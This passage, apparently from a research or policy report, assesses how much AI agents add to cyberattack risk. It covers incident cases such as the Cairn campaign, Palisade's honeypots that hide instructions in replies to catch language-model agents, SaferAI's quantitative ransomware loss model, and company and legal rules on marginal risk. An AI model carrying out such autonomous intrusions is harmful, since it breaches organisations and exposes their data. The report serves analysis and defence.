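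Fagerland estimated that using the models cost about $5,000, or roughly $4 per site attempted. About one attempt in 12 succeeded, so each success cost about $50. Lin and colleagues priced a professional tester at about $60 an hour. At that rate, a person would have to try 12 sites in 50 minutes to match the agents' cost per success. That leaves about four minutes per site, which is too short to search an unfamiliar website properly. For this kind of attack, where each site has different weaknesses, agents were much cheaper than skilled labour.

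It is harder to say whether the agents did better than a script would have, because nobody knows how many of the 1,200 sites an ordinary scanner would have found a way into. In one case, the agents failed on a company's main application, searched records for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it. Fagerland called this "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond people who only run other people's programs. But he was describing the breaches that impressed him, and some of the other hundred may have been easy.

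The known harm was also smaller than one might expect from the number. Reuters couldn't determine how much data the hacker took. The equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the home appliance maker SharkNinja described its hacked site as a separate one holding only product support information.

Matthews reports that attackers have broken into companies' cloud accounts to use AI models at the companies' expense, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. This harm hardly existed before there were expensive AI models to misuse this way, and an assessment that counts only the break-ins agents carry out would miss it.

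### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks real and vulnerable but has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to log in is an attacker. Honeypots record attackers whether or not they use AI, so they can provide a total to compare the AI cases with. Incident reports lack such a total.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, set up honeypots to look for agents among the usual bots. It hid instructions in the text that the honeypots sent back to visitors. Conventional bots ignore such instructions, but a language model may follow them. Palisade also timed the replies, since a person can't read a question and type an answer within a second or two. In an early count, up to spring 2025, the honeypots recorded about 11 million access attempts and a handful of suspected agents, fewer than one per million attempts.

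Agents therefore made up a negligible share of the indiscriminate attacks that reached any computer on the internet at that time. This fits the economics of mass attacks, which scripts already carry out for almost nothing. The count is much weaker evidence about attacks on chosen victims, because a system aimed at French media websites has no reason to visit a decoy. It would also have missed any agent that ignored the hidden instructions, since that agent would have looked like an ordinary bot.

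Agents' share of attempts is a poor measure of the harm they do. The Cairn campaign breached over 100 companies with 1,200 attempts, which would have made up only about one in 9,000 if added to Palisade's 11 million. The units differ somewhat, since one attempt on a website involves many connections, but the share would still be small if this figure were off by a factor of ten. Palisade's early count also predates every incident described here, so it can't show how common agents are now.

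GreyNoise runs a worldwide network of decoys and had been tracking one of the PaperCut attacker's addresses since July, well before that campaign. Such networks could in principle show how the share of agents changes from month to month. But telling agents from scripts will get harder if more attackers, like the PaperCut attacker, have agents write a conventional tool that then makes most of the connections.

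### Missing comparisons

No incident report includes a matching count of attacks without AI. Google's zero-day figures come closest. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These figures cover all attackers, so they don't depend on identifying which attacks used AI. The August count is nearly three times the 2025 average, as one would expect if AI had made flaws much easier to find. But August is a single month, and defenders with better AI tools may also have noticed attacks they would once have missed.

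Investigators seldom estimate what attackers would have managed without AI. Eyal Sela of the Israeli security company Gambit did so for a Russian-speaking gang that broke into seven companies with help from Cursor, a coding assistant. In eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, he guesses that the AI made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster". Many of the agent's commands failed at first, and the hackers kept correcting it. The guess is close to RAND's uncertain estimate for technical people with chatbots, and far below the gain the Cairn figures imply. A gang that steers an agent step by step saves some time but can attack far fewer targets than someone who leaves agents to work alone for weeks.

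The published cases are a biased sample. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found, so a reader who took them as typical would overestimate what agents add. The sample can also lead to an underestimate. Investigators found exploit_agent and the Cairn hackers because both had left their servers open. More careful criminals may be doing the same things unseen, and AI companies can't watch people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

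Nearly everyone who reports these incidents sells something related to them. Google published its November findings alongside *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Gemini-based security product. GreyNoise, NorForge, Blackpoint Cyber and Gambit are all security companies. Anthropic's position is more mixed, since a report that criminals misuse Claude is embarrassing but also advertises how capable Claude is. Claims that an attack is the "first" of its kind deserve particular caution. In November 2025, Anthropic described an attack as the first carried out largely without human intervention. A year later, Google described another as the first carried out entirely without it, but Fagerland had described complete intrusions with no human help a month before Google's announcement.

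Commercial interest matters less when outsiders can check the facts. Reuters independently worked out the names of the Cairn victims from the hacker's activity, and several of the companies acknowledged an incident. GreyNoise published the attacker's traces, and Blackpoint Cyber separately described the PaperCut attacker's files. Those two cases deserve more weight than the 2025 espionage campaign, for which Anthropic is the only source. They are strong evidence that the attacks happened roughly as described, but they don't show how many would have happened without AI agents.

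### Incidents and forums compared

Hughes and colleagues found that generative AI had changed cybercrime little up to the end of 2025, but the incident reports describe agents breaking into hundreds of organisations. Much of this conflict disappears when the evidence is arranged by date.

| Period | Forums | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2025 | Much interest, little practical change | Two notable agent campaigns from Anthropic; mostly productivity gains in Google's account |
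| January to mid-2026 | Coding with Claude becomes normal; first practical uses of agents | First zero-day exploit believed to be AI-built; agent systems used against companies in Asia |
| August to November 2026 | Not covered by Hughes and colleagues | PaperCut, Cairn and exploit_agent |

Google's investigators and the academics reading forums reached much the same conclusion about late 2025. Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as having its own model, actually relied on commercial ones, and Hughes and colleagues found the same of other criminal chatbots. Most of the large agent campaigns came after the last of the counted forum threads. Better models are the obvious reason, but not the most powerful ones, since Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in the hacking operations it disrupted up to August 2026. In *Powerful new AI models are behind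 a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University attributes the rise to models' better coding skills and their ability to operate other software. She adds that open models of similar capability are cheaper for attackers, though harder to set up.

The extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025 both fall within the period that the forum study covers, so timing can't explain why they differ from the study's findings. The type of actor is enough to explain the espionage campaign, because government hackers don't discuss their work on open forums. It explains less about the criminals. Any forum user with some savings could have done what the Cairn hacker did, using software that anyone can download and spending about the price of a used car.

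Agents may so far mainly increase what people can do when they already know what to ask for. The Cairn hacker knew enough to specify preferred methods of intrusion, and ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but none of the cases described here clearly involves a beginner, and the beginners on the forums were still complaining in 2026 that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI.

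The rest of the gap comes from differences in method. Forum researchers look for what is common among thousands of people, while incident investigators look for what is new or serious and can publish on a single case. A technology can be rare among criminals and still do a lot of harm if each user can attack a thousand targets. Fagerland found only about two dozen malicious copies of Cairn, and one of them accounted for over 100 breached companies. Two dozen people could easily go unnoticed among the users of a large forum, especially if they had no reason to post.

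## Numerical risk estimates and release decisions

Experiments, forum studies and incident reports each measure part of the marginal risk, such as how often an agent succeeds or how many companies an attacker reached. People deciding whether to release a model or restrict it by law need an estimate of the total marginal risk. Researchers have tried to estimate this by identifying where in an attack AI saves the most money, and by multiplying estimates of the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage per successful attack to get a yearly loss.

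### The cost of each stage

Some stages of a cyberattack have always been expensive. Finding an unknown flaw, for example, can take an expert months, so only people with plenty of money or skill could do it. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main risk from advanced AI is a sharp fall in the cost of such stages.

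The Google DeepMind team borrowed its method from inflation statistics. A statistics office prices the same basket of goods every year, and the researchers propose to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve. To fill the basket, they studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and ransomware. They divided attacks into seven stages, from researching the target to stealing its data. They then used records of past break-ins and experts' estimates of relative costs to look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill.

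An invented example shows why bottlenecks matter. Suppose an attack costs $1,000, with $100 spent on research, $600 on writing an exploit and $300 on everything else. A model that makes research 90% cheaper saves the attacker $90, while one that makes exploit writing 90% cheaper saves $540 and reduces the total to $460. The bottleneck is then the $300 spent on everything else, and further improvements in exploit writing would save at most another $60.

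Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks that involved avoiding detection or identification, but on only about 6% of those involving exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that the model might make attackers faster but would not give them "breakthrough capabilities". That conclusion is now far out of date, because a year later Claude Mythos Preview made its largest jump in exploit writing. The researchers' warning that most tests neglect the other stages of an attack remains more relevant.

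Success rates also don't measure how much easier a model makes an attack. The researchers planned to combine time, reliability and required skill into a "cost differential score", with people and non-AI tools as the baseline. Instead, they reported how many challenges the model solved and inferred possible savings from that. Even an accurate estimate of those savings wouldn't show how many more attacks would follow.

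### A yearly loss in dollars

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, tries to estimate the harm itself. It contains nine models, for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Each uses the same formula:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

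The team first estimated these four factors for a world in which criminals gain nothing significant from AI, then for one in which they have AI of a given ability, as measured by two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench uses 40 real flaws that people had reported to companies for a reward. In effect, the researchers asked how many gangs there would be, and how often they would succeed, if criminals had a model that could solve a particular task. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), tells experts to consider both that existing criminals may do more and that less skilled ones may join in.

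*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had piloted this with a single factor. Experts considered a gang with a 25% chance of successfully developing and deploying malware without a language model, and thought the models of the time might add 5–10%.

Asking experts about every factor takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 experts and recruited nine, who each made 50 estimates for just one of the nine models. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a plausible range, and their confidence that the true value fell within it. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. To cover all nine models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Finally, a computer drew a value for each factor from the estimated ranges, multiplied the values together,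 and repeated this 100,000 times to show how uncertain the result was.

### The ransomware model

The model SaferAI published in full covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. The modeled attackers are gangs of about ten people who rent their ransomware, break in through flaws in internet-facing software, and both steal and encrypt the victim's files.

The table shows the main inputs. Each cell gives the most likely value, followed by the 5th to 95th percentile range. The values with AI come from the simulated experts.

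| Input | Without AI | With AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) |
| Chance of getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) |
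| Chance of encrypting the files | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5m) | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.8m) |

An attack must also pass four easier steps, such as copying the data out, which each succeed 85–90% of the time. The team didn't ask for new estimates for these steps because AI had little room to improve them. Multiplying the chances of success for all nine steps up to encryption gives an overall success rate of 6.4% without AI.

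Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would therefore succeed about 128 times a year. Each success costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since 30% of victims pay about $550,000. SaferAI rounded the total to $0.8 million per successful attack and put the yearly loss at $102 million.

The simulation's most likely loss was $103 million with late-2025 AI, in a range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. It rose to $196 million, in a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion, with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

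The $102 million and $103 million figures come from different methods, so their closeness doesn't show that the AI of 2025 added almost nothing. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each input, while the AI figure is the peak of the simulated results. When many uncertain probabilities are multiplied, one low value makes the whole product low, so the peak can be far below the product of the best guesses. In the simulation, the most likely success rate with AI was only 1.6%, although the simulated experts estimated that AI made all five steps in the table easier.

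Multiplying the most likely values with AI, as was done for the baseline, gives a rough but fairer comparison. The success rate becomes about 10%, and the yearly loss about $246 million, more than twice the baseline. For AI that solves both benchmarks, the same calculation gives a yearly loss of about $555 million. SaferAI instead compared average simulated losses and found that the AI of 2025 increased them in seven of its nine models.

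### Guesses in the ransomware model

The recovery cost has the strongest support. It comes from a survey by the security company Sophos, which may overstate the usual cost because it asked companies about their most serious attack. The average ransom has weaker support because the team multiplied a reported payment of $106,000 by about five, assuming that a few very large payments raise the average as they had in an earlier year. Without that adjustment, the total would be only 16% lower, because most of the damage is recovery cost.

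The number of gangs matters much more. SaferAI assumed that ransomware services had about 700 customers, based partly on one service that had about 190. It then assumed that a third were ten-person gangs and that two-fifths of those attacked companies of this size. It narrowed the number further using published figures for the share of gangs that both steal and encrypt files, which vary widely between sources, and the share that get in through software flaws. Reasonable changes to these shares produce anything from one gang to 40.

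There is also hardly any data on failed attacks. The team settled on 200 attempts per gang, after calculating 150 from the staff time an attack needs, 350 from past successes, and 400 from assuming that a gang wants a ransom about once a month.

The calculation from past successes depends on whether a customer of a ransomware service is one person or a whole gang. Records suggest three or four successful attacks a year per customer. SaferAI treated a customer as one person in this calculation, so a gang of ten would have about 35 successes a year. But when counting gangs, it treated each gang as one customer, which would mean only three or four successes per gang. The model's own inputs imply about 13. Losses could therefore be nearly three times as high if the records count individuals, or about a quarter as high if they count gangs.

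A separate check favours the middle figure. If everyone who rents ransomware earned as much as the gangs in the model, they would collect about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with a recorded worldwide total of $813 million in 2024. The total would be about $1.6 billion with 35 successes per gang, and about $160 million with three or four. The model's estimate of what each gang earns is therefore plausible, but this check can't show whether ten such gangs exist.

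The estimates of AI's effect are even more of a guess, because nobody has data linking benchmark scores to crime. Some of the links are also strained. SaferAI used Cybench to estimate how AI affects ransom negotiations, reasoning that some of the benchmark's tasks involve cryptography. Phishing showed the largest increase with 2025 AI, although neither benchmark tests persuasion.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. For the ransomware model as a whole, the human experts expected much larger increases in losses, in some cases more than ten times those the simulated experts expected. The human experts also made some odd judgements. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

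In two of the nine models, losses fell with the AI of 2025. This is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the rare, very large losses that raise an average. The simulated experts also thought AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

Experiments could replace some of these guesses. In the model, the figure for spreading to other machines rises from 65% to 70%. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, an agent gave testers a much larger boost in reaching an internal network. The two measures aren't the same, but the gap suggests that the simulated experts underestimated how much agents help.

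Recent incidents suggest the same thing. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine models, because the simulated experts expected a lack of infrastructure and the risk of arrest to hold attackers back. Yet the PaperCut attacker got into nearly twice as many organisations in one campaign as a ten-person gang using AI tries to attack in a year in the model. The attacker took full control of very few of them, so attempts that cost almost nothing may also achieve less.

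SaferAI's models leave out improvements in defence and assume that criminals can use AI without any safeguards, both of which make the estimates too high. They also leave out new kinds of attack, which makes the estimates too low. The models multiply a baseline by the uplift from AI, so an attack that nobody attempts today gets an estimate of zero, however large the uplift.

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Comparing the results with and without AI is somewhat safer, because some errors cancel out. If the estimates are 10 gangs without AI and 12 with it, but the real numbers are 20 and 24, both totals double and the ratio stays the same. Critics can also identify which of a model's inputs they reject and recalculate the result, which is difficult with a verdict such as "low marginal risk".

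### Marginal risk in company rules

Developers and governments have mostly used marginal risk without quantifying it. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on whether the government should restrict open-weight models. It considered the risks that publishing a model adds beyond those of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended that the government monitor the risks. When evidence is scarce, a marginal test favours release, because those who want restrictions have to show that the model adds risk.

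OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses marginal risk to decide which dangers the company tracks most closely. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An outcome is net new if it could not be achieved with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

That wording answers the simplest version of the sceptical argument, that a skilled team with scripts could have carried out the same attack in 2021. The attack could still count as new if it now takes one person and $5,000, as the Cairn campaign did.

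Most automated misuse falls below the severity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The losses in SaferAI's ransomware model would have to grow about two-thousandfold to reach $200 billion. Agents could therefore increase ordinary fraud and extortion many times over without triggering the framework's strictest rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects more generally to requiring that a danger meet all the criteria. A severe new danger that nobody knows how to measure would fall outside the tracked categories, although OpenAI can place it on a separate list for research.

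Once OpenAI tracks a danger, it relies mainly on capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks in a similar way. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level and would need stronger safeguards.

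These rules may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in a separate document on complying with Californian and European rules that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version. The announcement about Astra two weeks later still linked to the April 2025 version.

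Under Meta's 2025 framework, the test was whether a particular model uniquely enabled a catastrophe. Two equally dangerous models could both fall outside that definition, because each would enable the same catastrophe as the other. OpenAI's "net new" test avoids this problem by comparing each model with what was possible in 2021, before either existed.

### Marginal risk in law

The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe the code as voluntary, detailed guidance on complying with the Act. They find that the code calls for extensive measures against malicious misuse, although the Act itself contains little on the subject.

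The code, as published in July 2025, lets developers skip some requirements, such as certain outside evaluations, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. Broadly, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on the relevant tests of dangerous abilities and must not create new routes to harm. This is stricter than allowing each model to be slightly more dangerous than the last, because a model that is clearly more capable does not qualify for the exemption.

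Agents make such comparisons harder. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, but an agent can plan and adapt over long sequences of actions, and its owner can give it new tools. Two models with equal scores at release could therefore pose very different risks a few months later.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law excludes risks from information that a model provides if people can find substantially similar information elsewhere. The other source can't be a foundation model, so the baseline for this exclusion is what people can find without AI, and a developer can't cite a competitor's chatbot.

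The exclusion suits chatbots better than agents. A chatbot that repeats a published description of a flaw is providing public information, but an agent that finds vulnerable computers and uses the description to break into them is doing much more, so the exclusion would presumably not apply. SB 53 also excludes harm from a model used with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If an agent runs an ordinary scanner, a court might have to decide whether the agent's choices added anything important to what the scanner did.

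### How small increases add up

If a company compares each new model only with the previous one, the total risk can grow without anyone deciding to accept it. Suppose the company releases any model that increases expected harm by less than 10%, and each new model increases it by 8%. Every model would pass, but after nine releases expected harm would have about doubled (1.08⁹ ≈ 2).

Competition adds to the problem. Suppose two companies have identical models, and releasing either or both would cause the same $20 million in extra harm. The first release adds $20 million and the second adds nothing. Once both models are out, withdrawing either one alone also changes nothing, so each company can truthfully say that its own model makes no difference, and the $20 million is attributed to neither.

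The Shapley value, a method from game theory, could divide the $20 million between the two companies. SaferAI uses it, but for the factors within an attack rather than for companies. The method averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. Each company would add $20 million in one order and nothing in the other, so each would be responsible for $10 million. This divides responsibility sensibly, but it doesn't show how much one company could prevent by acting alone.

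Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, under which the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. OpenAI would have to judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, announce any reduction in its safeguards, keep them stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove it. Announcing the change would at least let outsiders object. Requiring stronger safeguards than the rival's is weaker protection, because if competitors keep lowering their standards, OpenAI could keep lowering its own as long as they stayed slightly higher.

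One way to stop the drift is to fix the date of the baseline. OpenAI does this for biological and chemical weapons, where the "High" threshold compares a beginner using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Nine successive increases of 8% would then show up as a doubling. But the comparison increasingly relies on old data or on volunteers who are no longer used to working without AI.

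A regulator could also limit the total increase since a given date. With a limit of 25%, the third release in the example would fail, because three increases of 8% compound to about 26%. But a numerical limit would be very hard to enforce, because no current estimate could reliably detect a change of 8%. SaferAI's range for the ransomware model runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200, and the human and simulated experts disagreed widely about how much AI increased the loss.

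Absolute thresholds avoid much of this, because developers can test whether a model completes certain attacks without estimating worldwide losses. Astra's rating depends on what Astra can do, regardless of what other companies have released. But a threshold doesn't account for the risk from models below it. Ten models that each fall just short could together do more harm than one that reaches it, especially if they are cheaper and more widely used.

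The opposite worry is that rules that ignore how much risk a tool adds beyond existing ones will restrict tools that add none. A rule against any software that can exploit known flaws would cover Metasploit, which has been free for years. Applying it to a new model that does no better would inconvenience people who test their own systems, while attackers kept using Metasploit. A fixed baseline can cause the same problem as it ages. An ordinary coding assistant may seem to add a lot to misuse compared with the tools of 2021, but withdrawing one of a dozen similar assistants would barely reduce misuse.

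This objection is much stronger against one company acting alone than against a law that applies to every developer. Criminals can switch to another model if one company holds its own back, but switching doesn't help them if every developer has to add the same safeguard. In that case, the relevant harm is what all the developers' models cause together. Open-weight models limit what such a law can achieve, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. For misuse that those copies can already carry out, restricting new models would prevent only the additional harm caused by the new models being better, cheaper or easier to use.
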